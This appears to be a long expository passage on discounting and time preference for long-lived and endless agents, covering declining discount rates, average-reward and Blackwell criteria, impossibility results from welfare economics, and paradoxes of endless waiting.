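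The calculation is the same as for an unknown hazard, but Halevy, crediting Omar Azfar, notes that averaging economists' opinions leads to inconsistent choices. An agent that survives for a century learns that its hazard is probably low, but planners don't learn which economists were right just because a century has passed, especially if the economists disagree about ethics. Planners who average the same opinions again in a hundred years will therefore apply 4 per cent to a year that today's planners discount at 1.2 per cent. If the economists disagree about how much investments will earn, the later planners will have learned something and may have good reason to depart from the original plan.

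Official schedules of declining rates have the same problem. The British Treasury's standard guidance sets a discount rate of 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years of a project and lowers it in stages to 1 per cent after 300 years. The years are counted from the date of the appraisal, so a year 40 years away gets a rate of 3 per cent now and 3.5 per cent in an appraisal 30 years later.

Doubts about whether a payoff will arrive give a better reason for a declining discount rate, because waiting can resolve them. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) adapt the argument from unknown hazards to payoffs that people don't find fully credible. They find that the effective rate falls as the wait lengthens, and they treat this effect as additional to pure time preference.

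### Programs that look further ahead as they gain data

A learning program may need a lengthening horizon even if it is in no danger, because early on it has too little data to judge plans whose results take a long time to appear. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) therefore presents a program whose discount factor rises towards 1 as it gains experience. The program uses a form of Q-learning that assigns optimistic values to actions it has rarely tried.

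They illustrate it with a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1. Slow service is free, while fast service costs $0.50 per step. Slow service can keep a customer waiting, and the longest wait among the last dozen customers affects how many new ones arrive. The best policy is to always use fast service, which earns $0.50 per step on average, but the benefit appears only after the station's reputation has recovered. Two simpler programs, one of which tested whether small amounts of fast service raised profits, never moved away from slow service. The program with the lengthening horizon eventually learned that its choices affected arrivals, and earned more.

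The program that Dong and colleagues analyze has a horizon that grows in proportion to the fifth root of its age. Ignoring constants, the horizon reaches 10 after 100,000 steps and 100 after ten billion. It therefore becomes an ever smaller share of the program's age, whereas Hutter's agent looks ahead by a fixed proportion of its age. In return, the program doesn't need to know how long it will run, though knowing would help. Dong and colleagues show that its total loss over T steps is at most on the order of T^(4/5), and report that a version given T in advance could achieve T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, those limits are about 63,000 and 10,000 units.

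Later designs use the same idea. *POMRL* (2022) adapts the fifth-root schedule to a program that works through a series of related tasks, so it plans further ahead as it completes more of them. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022), the program guesses what its environment is like, follows the best plan for that guess and makes a new guess with probability 1−γ at each step. As γ rises, the program plans further ahead and keeps each guess longer, because longer plans take more time to carry out.

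Raising γ in this way breaks Lattimore and Hutter's condition. A program that starts with γ = 0.9 plans to take 10 units at step 100 rather than 11 units at step 105. If γ has risen to 0.99 by step 100, it will prefer to wait for the 11. This reversal matters less than it would for Strotz's consumer, because the designers want a high average reward throughout and use the discount factor only to limit plans to lengths the data can support. The program changes its plan because it can now evaluate longer ones.

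Hutter's age-based weights avoid such reversals but are harder to use in common learning methods. These methods improve their estimates in rounds, and a discount factor of 0.99 ensures that the largest error shrinks by at least 1 per cent in each round. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that this guarantee disappears if the factor from one step to the next approaches 1, as it does with both hyperbolic weights and Hutter's. It therefore caps the factor below 1. A cap of 0.999 would permanently limit the effective horizon of Hutter's agent to 1,000 steps, which brings back the original objection. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to other time-consistent weights only if they fall faster than an exponential, which excludes Hutter's.

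### Problems with a lengthening horizon

An agent with age-based weights chooses differently depending on when its count of steps began, even when its prospects are identical. Suppose Hutter's agent meets the rising series of rewards that starts at 1/2. If the series begins at step 1 of the agent's life, the agent takes the 1/2 immediately. If the same series begins at step 100, the agent waits for the seventh reward, which is 7/8.

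A horizon that lengthens with an agent's age is reasonable if age is evidence of how safe the agent is, but arbitrary if the count of its age began for some other reason. A company that changes its legal form may be two hundred years old by one count and a year old by another, but the change gives it no reason to become more impatient.

Hutter recommends his weights partly because they require no preset time-scale. But at the first step, a reward one step later counts for only a third as much as an immediate one, whether a step is a second or a year. A designer can avoid this by starting the step count at 1,000, but that means choosing a time-scale. The choice matters less as the agent gets older.

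The exponent is a more lasting problem. Weights that fall as 1/k² give a half-weight horizon of about k, but weights that fall as 1/k^1.5 give one of about 3k, and weights that fall as 1/k^1.1 give one of about 1,000k. All of them are time-consistent. If the weights represent chances of survival, the exponent is the shape a of the agent's original beliefs about its hazard. These are the results for an agent when b+t has reached 1,000 steps:

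| Shape a | Median remaining life | Expected remaining life | Half-weight horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 260 | 500 | 414 |
| 2 | 414 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 587 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 1.1 | 878 | 10,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | infinite | infinite |

The half-weight horizon is no longer the median life, because a few very long lives account for much of the weight. The median remaining life changes by less than a factor of four across the table, while the half-weight horizon goes from 414 steps to infinity. The horizon therefore depends mostly on how likely the agent thinks extremely long lives are. The agent can't determine how likely they are from its own survival so far, and records of other agents would help only if they covered a great many very long lives.

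When a is 1 or less, the sum of the weights is infinite. This can happen with ordinary beliefs. An agent that initially considers every chance of ending per step, from 0 to 1, equally likely has a 1/k chance of reaching step k. Its expected life is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Earning 1 unit per step then has the same infinite discounted sum as earning half a unit per step.

Researchers usually exclude this case by assumption. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) treats a task of unknown length as a form of discounting, weighting each step by the chance that the task lasts that long. It requires the average length to be finite, which rules out the weights 1/(1+h) at step h but allows 1/hᵖ for any p above 1. Lattimore and Hutter allow weights with an infinite sum only in environments where rewards dwindle quickly enough to keep the total finite. These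 assumptions keep the sums finite, but they don't give an agent a reason to believe that its expected life is finite.

A small hazard that the agent can't escape would also make the sum finite, but it would stop the horizon from lengthening. If the agent knows its risk of ending is at least 0.1 per cent per step, its expected remaining life can't exceed 1,000 steps, however long it has survived. A pure time preference of 0.1 per cent per step limits its effective horizon in the same way. For its horizon to keep lengthening, the agent has to think its hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero. If it gives those tiny hazards enough probability, the discounted sum becomes infinite, and the agent needs another way to compare plans.

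## Valuing an endless future without discounting

An agent whose life has a fixed end can add up its rewards without discounting them. *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2014) cites Sébastien de Vauban, a military engineer under Louis XIV, who noted that a replanted forest takes nearly 100 years to start producing and 200 to produce fully. He added up the costs and benefits without discounting, assuming that society would last at least another 200 years.

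Adding up value can fail to rank plans when the future has no end. One unit a day forever adds up to infinity, and so does two units a day or one unit every thousand years. An agent that compared plans by their totals would be indifferent among the three.

### Average reward

One substitute is the average reward. The agent averages its rewards over the first m steps and takes the number that this average approaches as m grows. The three streams are then worth 1, 2 and about 0.000003 units a day.

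Khan and Stinchcombe apply this kind of patience to a fishery. Suppose that e fish left in the water become e + 0.4e(1 − e/1000) a year later. The yearly gain is largest at e = 500, which allows a catch of 100 fish a year for ever. An agent that maximises its average catch builds the stock up to that level, even if it starts with ten fish and has to catch nothing for 14 years. An agent with a yearly discount factor of 5/6 would let the stock settle at 250 and catch only 75 a year.

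But no finite stretch of an endless life affects the average, as Hutter points out. An agent that leaves the full fishery alone for another thousand years has the same average as one that starts fishing at once. Khan and Stinchcombe make this indifference to finite changes part of their definition of patience.

Permanent losses, by contrast, matter more than anything else. In a version of the fishery where growth is random and the agent miscounts the fish, a plan that lets the fish die out in finite time can't be best if another plan avoids extinction and has a positive long-run average. A patient agent of this kind is indifferent to delay but as cautious as possible about traps.

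The average may also never settle. Suppose an agent gets 1 unit on the first step, nothing for the next two, 1 unit per step for the next four, nothing for the next eight, and so on. Hutter shows that its average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. The agent could judge a future by the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, a rule that Khan and Stinchcombe consider, but this would make it pessimistic as well as patient.

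### Running totals

The overtaking rule compares the running totals of two streams. One stream is better if its total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. Under this rule the wasted thousand years count again, because the agent that starts fishing at once stays about 100,000 fish ahead forever.

The rule can't rank every pair of reward streams. Suppose the first stream's reward minus the second's is +1, −2, +2, −2, +2 and so on. The difference between their running totals then alternates between +1 and −1, so neither stays ahead. Comparing their average rewards doesn't rank them either, because a difference of 1 divided by a growing number of steps shrinks to zero.

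*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) describes overtaking and a close relative, catching up, as more standard than a rule that Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proposed in 2007. Basu and Mitra's rule leaves more pairs of streams unranked, because it requires the better stream to have at least as large a total up to some date and to be at least as good at every step afterwards. For example, overtaking ranks 3, 0, 3, 0, … above 1, 1, 1, 1, …, but Basu and Mitra's rule leaves them unranked because the first stream is worse at every second step.

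Overtaking depends on the order of the rewards. If the agent spread out the 3s so that one came every five steps, the steady stream would rank higher. This is a reason to doubt the criterion when the rewards belong to an infinite population with no natural order. The objection is weaker for a single life, because its days come in an order.

### Policies that are best at every high discount factor

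Discounting can rank the pair that overtaking can't. At any γ below 1, the differences +1, −2, +2, −2, … have a discounted sum of (1−γ)/(1+γ). This is positive, so the first stream ranks higher, though its lead shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proposed a criterion that avoids choosing a single discount factor. A policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each state, is Blackwell-optimal if it is best at every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Such a policy has the highest possible average reward. It also avoids wasting the first thousand years, which a policy could do without lowering its long-run average.

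Blackwell proved that when the numbers of states and actions are finite, some policy is best at every discount factor close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The discounted value of a policy from a given state is one polynomial in the discount factor γ divided by another, so two policies' values from that state are equal either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. A finite problem has finitely many policies to compare, so there is a last point below 1 at which any two of them swap places. Above that point the ranking never changes, so the same policy stays best. The discount factors from 0 to 1 therefore fall into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026). With infinitely many states, the swaps can continue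 all the way to 1, as they do in some problems where waiting always looks better.

The proof doesn't tell the agent where the last swap is. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three options, whose discounted values are as follows:

| Discount factor | 1 unit now | 6 units next step, then a loss of 8 | 8/3 units next step, then a loss of 16/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
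| 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 |

Taking 1 unit now is best at every factor from 1/2 upwards, so it is Blackwell-optimal. At 3/4, though, the last option ties with it. A designer who solved the problem at 3/4 might pick that option, which is worse at every higher factor. The safe threshold is therefore 3/4, not 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik say earlier work often overlooked this distinction. They also show that even with only two options, the best one can switch back and forth any number of times, at any discount factors. A designer who raises the discount factor a few times and gets the same answer can't be sure that raising it further won't change the answer.

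They prove a general upper bound on the threshold, but it is very close to 1. For a problem with ten states, where all probabilities and rewards are multiples of a tenth and no reward exceeds 1, the bound guarantees only that an effective horizon of about 10⁵⁵³ steps is long enough.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves on such limits. But earlier work that it cites found problems with n states that need a horizon on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, which passes a billion at about 90 states. An agent that wants only the highest average reward can use a shorter horizon. In deterministic games with whole-number rewards of at most W, 8Wn³ steps are enough, or 80,000 for ten states and rewards up to 10. None of these limits applies if the rewards and probabilities can be any real numbers.

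An agent that has to learn about its environment faces a further difficulty, because no amount of data can establish that two policies earn exactly the same reward per step in the long run, and even a tiny difference can change which one is better. In a simplified version of an example from *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025), one policy earns 3 units at once and then 2 per step, and the other earns nothing at first and then 2 + θ per step. If θ is exactly zero, the first policy is better at every discount factor. If θ is 0.001, the second is better, but only for an agent with an effective horizon of more than about 3,000 steps. If θ is a millionth, the horizon has to exceed 3 million. The discount factor above which the best policy stays the same therefore rises towards 1 as θ shrinks, then drops to 0 when θ reaches zero.

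Boone and Tuynman's method treats nearly equal policies as tied. As data accumulate, it narrows its tolerance, and the chance that it recommends a wrong policy falls to zero. But they prove that no method can confirm its answer in finite time, at any chosen level of confidence, unless exactly one policy passes the standard test for optimality. That condition excludes close cases like this one.

Tasks that end are easier to handle than endless ones. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that for any finite collection of tasks that end, a single discount factor close enough to 1 gives policies that are also best without discounting. But a designer who can't list the tasks in advance can't work out what that factor is.

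### When averages and discounted values agree

Average and discounted reward are more closely connected than these examples suggest. Hutter proves that, for the same stream of rewards, two limits are equal if both exist. The first is the limit, as m grows, of the average reward from the first step to step m. The second is the limit, as k grows, of the discounted value of all rewards from step k onwards, divided by the total weight of those steps. This holds for any bounded rewards and for any weights that never increase and have a finite sum, including exponential weights and Hutter's own age-based ones.

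Requiring both the average and the discounted value to settle is demanding. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average settles at 1/2, but at γ = 0.9 the discounted value keeps switching between 0.53 just before a reward and 0.47 just after it. If the runs get longer, with one step of reward, then two without, then three with, and so on, the average still settles at 1/2. The discounted value swings ever closer to 0 and 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's fixed horizon.

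Hutter's age-based weights give 1/2 in the second case, because the agent's horizon grows faster than the runs. He shows that if the average settles, the discounted value does too, provided the horizon grows at least in proportion to age. The converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age. His own weights meet both conditions, so either both quantities settle or neither does.

Khan and Stinchcombe use a related theorem by Hardy and Littlewood, in which the agent stays at its first step and γ rises towards 1 instead. The discounted value per unit of weight ends up between the lowest and highest levels to which the average keeps returning. For the stream with doubling runs, it ends up between 1/3 and 2/3.

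Hutter's theorem compares two measures of the same stream, so it doesn't imply that agents using different measures will choose the same stream. In an example adapted from *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019), an agent chooses every five days between 1 unit of reward on the first day and 2 units on the fifth. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, it always takes the smaller reward and averages 0.2 units a day instead of 0.4. It chooses the larger reward only if γ is above 0.84. The thousand wasted years also don't affect either limit in the theorem, because neither depends on any finite initial part of the stream.

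### Why some impatience is hard to avoid

Three results from economics suggest that an agent can't treat all dates of an endless life alike without giving up something else. The results were originally about societies with an endless series of generations, but they apply equally to the days of one endless life.

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Tjalling Koopmans assumed that an agent can give every endless stream of rewards a number, and that the number changes only slightly if no single step changes much. He also assumed that the first step matters, that preferences about the first step don't depend on later steps, that preferences about later steps don't depend on the first, and that there is a best stream and a worst one. Finally, he assumed stationarity, which means that if two streams begin with the same reward, removing it and moving everything else one step earlier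 doesn't change which stream is better.

He concluded that, for at least some streams, the agent must prefer to get the better of two rewards first. If trade-offs between the first two steps are also independent of later ones, the number must be a discounted sum with γ below 1. Roughly, independence allows the agent to add up the steps, stationarity makes the weight of each step the same fraction of the one before, and that fraction must be below 1 for an endless run of good days to have a finite value.

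Peter Diamond, in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), started instead by treating all steps equally. One premise, anonymity, is that swapping the rewards of two steps leaves the stream equally good. Another, strong Pareto, is that raising the reward at one step without lowering any other makes the stream better. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) restates the conclusion that no way of assigning numbers to streams satisfies both premises and also changes only slightly when the reward at every step changes slightly.

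Dropping this last requirement doesn't help. Basu and Mitra showed in 2003 that no assignment of numbers satisfies both anonymity and Pareto when there are at least two possible levels of reward, as *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) reports.

A short argument explains why. Let each reward be 0 or 1, and label the steps with all the fractions between 0 and 1, one per step. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let stream r pay 1 only at the steps whose labels are below r. Changing one of its 0s to a 1 must raise its value, which leaves a gap between the old and new values. For any larger s below 1, stream s pays 1 at infinitely many steps where stream r pays 0. Swapping the extra 1 into one of those steps doesn't change the improved stream's value, and stream s is still better because it also pays 1 at the rest of them. So the gaps for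 r and s can't overlap, and each must contain a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, because only the fractions can be put in a single list, so the values of r can't each have their own gap.

A defender of perfect patience has to reject one of the premises. She might give up assigning a number to each stream but keep a complete ranking, in which every pair of streams is either ranked or tied. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist. But *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) shows that if rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, every such ranking is non-constructive, meaning that mathematicians can prove it exists but can't write down a rule that an agent could follow.

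She might instead weaken the Pareto premise. In Dubey and Laguzzi's weaker version, a stream must get a higher number than another if it is no worse at any step and better at all but finitely many. They prove that streams can be given numbers that satisfy both this condition and anonymity exactly when the possible rewards don't include a sequence that, like the integers, rises forever in one direction and falls forever in the other. Such numbers exist if the possible rewards are 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not if they are all the values between 0 and 1.

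Their rule for whole-number levels also satisfies stationarity, so stationarity alone doesn't force an agent to be impatient. Under this rule, the stream with fewer steps at the lowest level is better. If the counts are equal and finite, the same comparison applies to the next level. Few patient agents would want to follow this rule, because it ranks two days at level 1 followed by level 2 for ever above three days at level 1 followed by level 100 for ever. It also treats a life that alternates between levels 1 and 100 as no better than one that stays at level 1.

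The agent's best option is probably to give up completeness. Overtaking satisfies anonymity, because swapping two rewards stops affecting the running totals once both dates have passed. It also satisfies Pareto, because one extra unit puts a stream ahead for good. It leaves some pairs of streams unranked, but that matters only if the agent has to choose between such a pair. Average reward satisfies anonymity but not Pareto, since one better day doesn't change the average. Blackwell's criterion fails anonymity because a reward today beats the same reward tomorrow at every γ below 1, though the difference shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

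None of the three results sets a minimum rate of impatience. A discounted sum with an effective horizon of a trillion years satisfies all of Koopmans's premises.

### Judging programs that never stop

Researchers who design learning programs disagree about which criterion to use for tasks that never end, such as routing internet traffic or managing a warehouse. Naik and colleagues argue against discounting in these tasks. Their main objection applies to programs that can't represent every policy, which in practice includes any program whose task has a very large number of states.

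The usual discounted criterion compares two policies state by state. If a program can represent every policy, one of them is best from every state. Otherwise, there may be no best policy among those it can represent. For example, a delivery robot's network might be able to learn to drive well in cities or on country roads but not both, and the criterion wouldn't rank either policy above the other.

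A designer can fix this by giving each state a weight and averaging the discounted values. Naik and colleagues object to weighting states by where the program starts, since it may never return there. The natural alternative is to weight each state by how much time the program spends in it. The expected reward at every future step is then the average reward, r̄, so the weighted value is r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …), or r̄/(1−γ). The policy with the highest average reward therefore has the highest weighted value, whatever the discount factor.

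They accept that discounting might still have a use inside an algorithm. But programs that pick the action with the highest discounted value can make the mistake in the five-day example. Raising γ doesn't reliably help, because the threshold it must exceed is unknown and learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) repeat these arguments in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* and report that their average-reward method did better than methods based on discounting in tasks without resets. They studied goals where success doesn't depend on what happens in any finite opening period. For example, a robot that has to keep returning to a charging point forever hasn't failed, however late it starts. Finite stretches don't affect the average, which is an advantage for goals like this. The method also assumes that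 the program can get from any state to any other, apart from some it may leave for good early on. This assumption excludes most traps, which are the main danger in a long life.

Experiments support keeping discounting as a practical device. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested five well-known methods on 21 simulated robot tasks and video games. All five did poorly with large discount factors. They also did poorly when the same constant was added to every reward, even though this doesn't change the best policy in an endless task.

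The r̄/(1−γ) formula helps explain both problems. If a program averages 5 units per step at γ = 0.999, its discounted values are all around 5,000, so it can easily miss a difference of 1 or 2 units between actions. Wan and colleagues had the programs subtract an estimate of the average reward from each reward, which removes most of this constant. This improved performance or left it unchanged across the tasks. Performance still fell as γ approached 1, but much less sharply, so they conclude that choosing a suitable discount factor remains useful. This doesn't contradict Naik and colleagues, because Wan and colleagues measured success by average reward and used γ only as a setting of the program.

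Besides the choice of criterion, the lack of resets also caused difficulty. In one task, a simulated swimmer kept turning, so the angles it observed kept moving further from any it had seen before. Recording each angle within a single full turn raised the scores of three of the methods by about 350 to 1,600 per cent.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, want to stop judging such programs by optimal policies. They argue that if a program should never stop learning, its environment can't have a fixed policy that would be best forever, because finding it would end the learning. It is also impossible to estimate a program's expected total reward by rerunning it from the same starting point, since the real world can't be reset.

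They propose a standard called hindsight rationality. The program's regret at a past moment is how much more discounted reward it would have expected from then on if it had changed its policy in some systematic way, such as always following one fixed policy. The program meets the standard if its average regret falls to zero for every change on a chosen list. The average weights all moments equally, however late they come, and the standard assumes almost nothing about the environment.

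Bowling and Elelimy respond to three objections. The first is that nobody can know what a different policy would have earned. They reply that a program can estimate this if it acts with enough randomness. The second is that a different policy would have led to different situations. They reply that the standard is deliberately limited to the situations the program was actually in. They concede the third objection, that the standard can't rank two programs, because each program's actions affect which situations it meets.

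Two other problems matter more for long lives. The comparisons still contain a discount factor, γ, and its value can change the result. At γ = 0.8, the agent in the five-day example has no regret about always taking the smaller reward, although it earns half of what it could. Bowling and Elelimy mention that a designer could instead set γ to 1 and count a fixed number of future steps, but the designer would still have to choose that number. The standard is also too lenient about traps. A program that destroys its own prospects on the first day has regret only for that day, so its average regret still falls to zero. Kosoy found the same weakness in other standards that evaluate an agent only from the situation it has reached.

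Work from 2026 has not settled on a replacement. Allamigeon and colleagues still look for optimal policies, though in finite problems whose rules are known. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, agree with Bowling and Elelimy that programs should be tested over one life without resets, and they propose a small simulated world for such tests. But they replace the single standard with ten desirable properties, such as keeping old skills while learning new ones, and know of no published test in which one program showed all ten. One of the properties is deciding how much delays, risks and competing goals should count, and revising those decisions as conditions change. The program therefore chooses how much weight to give the distant future, but there is no rule for judging whether it has chosen well.

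## Choices in which waiting always looks better

An agent that can rank all its plans may still have no best one. In Hutter's example of how "immortal agents are lazy", an agent can act only once, and acting at step k gives a reward of (k−1)/k. If the agent lives for m steps and doesn't discount, it should act at step m. An agent that plans this way for an endless life never acts, so it gets nothing, though it could have had almost 1.

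Average reward can't distinguish between these choices, because a single reward doesn't change the average over an endless life. The overtaking criterion ranks acting at each step above acting at the step before, and ranks never acting last. That ranking seems right, but it means there is no best step at which to act.

With discounting, there is a best step at which to stop waiting. Waiting from step k to step k+1 raises the reward from (k−1)/k to k/(k+1) and multiplies its weight by γ. The extra step is worthwhile if 1−γ is less than 1/k², so the agent should wait until k reaches the square root of its effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

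| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Best step to act | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 or 11 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.97 |

The choice of γ alone determines the answer, because nothing in the problem favours one row over another. The best step keeps changing as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal here.

In Hutter's other example, from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent values only holidays and earns s² days of holiday for every s days it works in a row. If it has 10,100 days to live, it should work for the first 100 and rest for the other 10,000. The longer its life, the longer it should work first, so an agent that extends this plan to an endless life works forever without taking a holiday.

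This second agent does have good plans available, such as working one day and resting one, then working two and resting four, then working three and resting nine, and so on. After 100 rounds it would have spent 98.5 per cent of its days resting, and the share would keep rising towards 100 per cent. Maximising average reward would lead it to a plan like this, but it goes wrong by copying the best plans for longer and longer finite lives.

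Changing preferences do not cause either agent's delay. Hutter's agent prefers later steps to earlier ones from the start, and its preference between any two steps never changes. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) demonstrates delay that does come from changing preferences, in a program with hyperbolic weights, which are not time-consistent.

### A wine, a charity and a bargain

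The philosopher John Pollock raised the problem in 1983 with a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but this wine improves for ever, and Pollock asks when we should drink it (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). An immortal owner of a normal bottle can drink it at its peak, so an endless life causes trouble only when combined with something that never stops getting better.

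*When to terminate a charitable trust?* (Landesman, 1995) gives a more realistic case, in which nobody has to live for ever. The founders of a trust decide once when it will close, and the trust will outlast them. Its money earns interest and people will still need help later, so whatever closing date the founders choose, a later one might help more people.

A trust can also give away part of its money each year. If its fund earns 3 per cent and it gives away 1 per cent, it can help more people every year without ever closing. But a trust that gives away half a per cent will eventually have helped more people in total, and one that gives away a quarter of a per cent will later overtake that. The founders therefore have no best share to give away, just as they had no best time to close.

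In the wine and trust cases, someone who waits for ever gets nothing. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes a bargain in which waiting also does harm. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, to be served before he collects any of the days he has earned. He accepts for the same reason, and does so every time the offer is repeated. If he stopped after ten days in Hell, he would have 20 days in Heaven, which would more than make up for them. But because he never stops, he spends eternity in Hell, which is far worse than refusing the first offer.

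### The argument by premises

All these cases have roughly the same structure:

1. The agent will last for ever, and so will its chance to act.
2. Whenever it might act, acting one step later would be better.
3. A rational agent never settles for an option when a better one is available.
4. No outcome is worse than never acting.

Together the premises imply that the agent has no rational option. Even waiting for ever violates the third premise, since almost any other choice is better.

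The agent waits forever only if it decides one step at a time, comparing the reward for acting now with the reward for acting at the next step. In doing so, it wrongly assumes that if it waits, it will act at the next step. Arntzenius and colleagues find this mistake in the man in Purgatory, who never asks which later offers he will accept. If he knew he would accept them all, he would see that the first offer was bad.

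Even with the mistake corrected, no pattern of choices is right at every step. Suppose Hutter's agent predicts its own later choices correctly but can't influence them. It should then wait if it will act later, and act now if it won't. Acting at step 50 is therefore right only if the agent would never act afterwards if it waited. But if it did wait, and was never going to act after step 51, it should act at step 51. *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Bacon, 2011) describes other decision problems of this kind, where an agent can respond rationally to any one choice in an endless series but not to all of them.

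Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the underlying feature "discontinuity at infinity". The later Hutter's agent plans to act, the closer its reward gets to 1. Never acting is the limit of these plans, but it earns a reward of 0. In most problems, the limit of ever better plans is itself a good plan, which may be why endless waiting can look reasonable.

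### Agents and prizes that don't last

One reply is that no agent is certain to live for ever. Hutter's agent should wait at step k only if its risk of dying before the next step is below 1/k². With a constant risk of 1 per cent, it should act at step 10 or 11, as it would with no risk and a discount factor of 0.99.

*An optimal stopping paradox*, a forum post, argues that mortality doesn't help. It describes a company that grows by a fixed amount at every step and has a constant risk of failing. According to the post, the owner faces the same problem at each moment, so if she waits at first she will never sell. But the problem changes, because she has more to lose as the company grows. By the same rule as for the growing store, she should sell after 100 steps if the risk is 1 per cent per step.

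A risk of ending doesn't always make an agent stop waiting, however. Suppose the agent whose risk of death is 1 per cent in its first century, and halves each century after that, can act once a century. Its risk is always below 1/k², so it always waits and is certain to get nothing, whether or not it lives for ever.

Even an agent that is certain to die eventually can face this problem. If a prize doubles every day and the agent has a 1 per cent daily risk of death, waiting one more day always multiplies the expected prize by 1.98. When the hazard is unknown, waiting can always look better even if the prize only grows steadily. Suppose the owner thinks the company has a b/(b+t) chance of surviving to time t, the hyperbolic formula that follows from one kind of uncertainty about the hazard. The expected value of selling at time t is then proportional to bt/(b+t), which keeps rising as t increases.

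Knowing the final step settles when to act, but it makes the agent vulnerable to small errors about that step. Hutter's agent would wait until step 10,000 if it expected to live that long, and would get nothing if its life ended at step 9,999.

In practice, waiting may stop improving the outcome while the agent is still around to wait. A trust that starts with $1 million and earns 3 per cent a year above inflation would have about $220 trillion after 650 years, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Long before then, it would run out of investments that paid so well, or a government would intervene. Landesman's founders therefore have good reason to doubt that a later date is always better, though they would still have to work out which date to choose.

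### Settling for good enough

An agent that can't have the best option might settle for one that is good enough, which philosophers call satisficing. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) adopts a version of this for cases with no best act. If rewards have an upper limit, the agent may choose any act whose reward is within some tiny distance of that limit. If the distance is one millionth, Hutter's agent may act at step 1,000,000 or any later step.

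In *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001), Peter Vallentyne points out a gap in this reply. If acting now is good enough, then waiting must be good enough too, since it leaves something even better available. An agent could therefore follow the rule, wait at every step and end up with nothing. He thinks the only solution is probably to judge whole strategies. Never acting is clearly not a good enough strategy, but acting at step 1,000 may be.

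Satisficing can also be a rule for when to stop, and that version has no such gap. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, describes a satisficer in a cafeteria who takes the first adequate meal she finds. Finding it ends her search, so the rule requires her to take it rather than merely allowing her to. If Hutter's agent counted 0.95 as adequate, the same rule would make it act at step 20.

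Schmidtz's main defence of such rules is that people have other things to do. Someone who spent years looking for a slightly better house would neglect the rest of her life. This defence doesn't apply to Hutter's agent, which has nothing else to do and loses nothing by waiting another step. But Schmidtz also points out that circumstances often don't determine a best choice, and that people then set their own limits, such as a month to find a house. The limit is partly arbitrary, but having one is better than searching for ever, and this is true for the immortal agent too.

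### Binding oneself to a date

A stopping rule works only if the agent follows it. When step 20 arrives, Hutter's agent can see that step 21 gives a larger reward, and it may revise what it counts as adequate. It could prevent this by binding itself in advance, as Strotz did with his salary. The owner of the wine could sign a contract to serve it at a dinner in 50 years.

Strotz's agent needs to bind itself because its preferences will change. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that an agent may need to do so even if its preferences stay the same and it reasons perfectly. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may keep any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, expulsion is worth −10, and Satan speeds up his offers to finish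 within two minutes.

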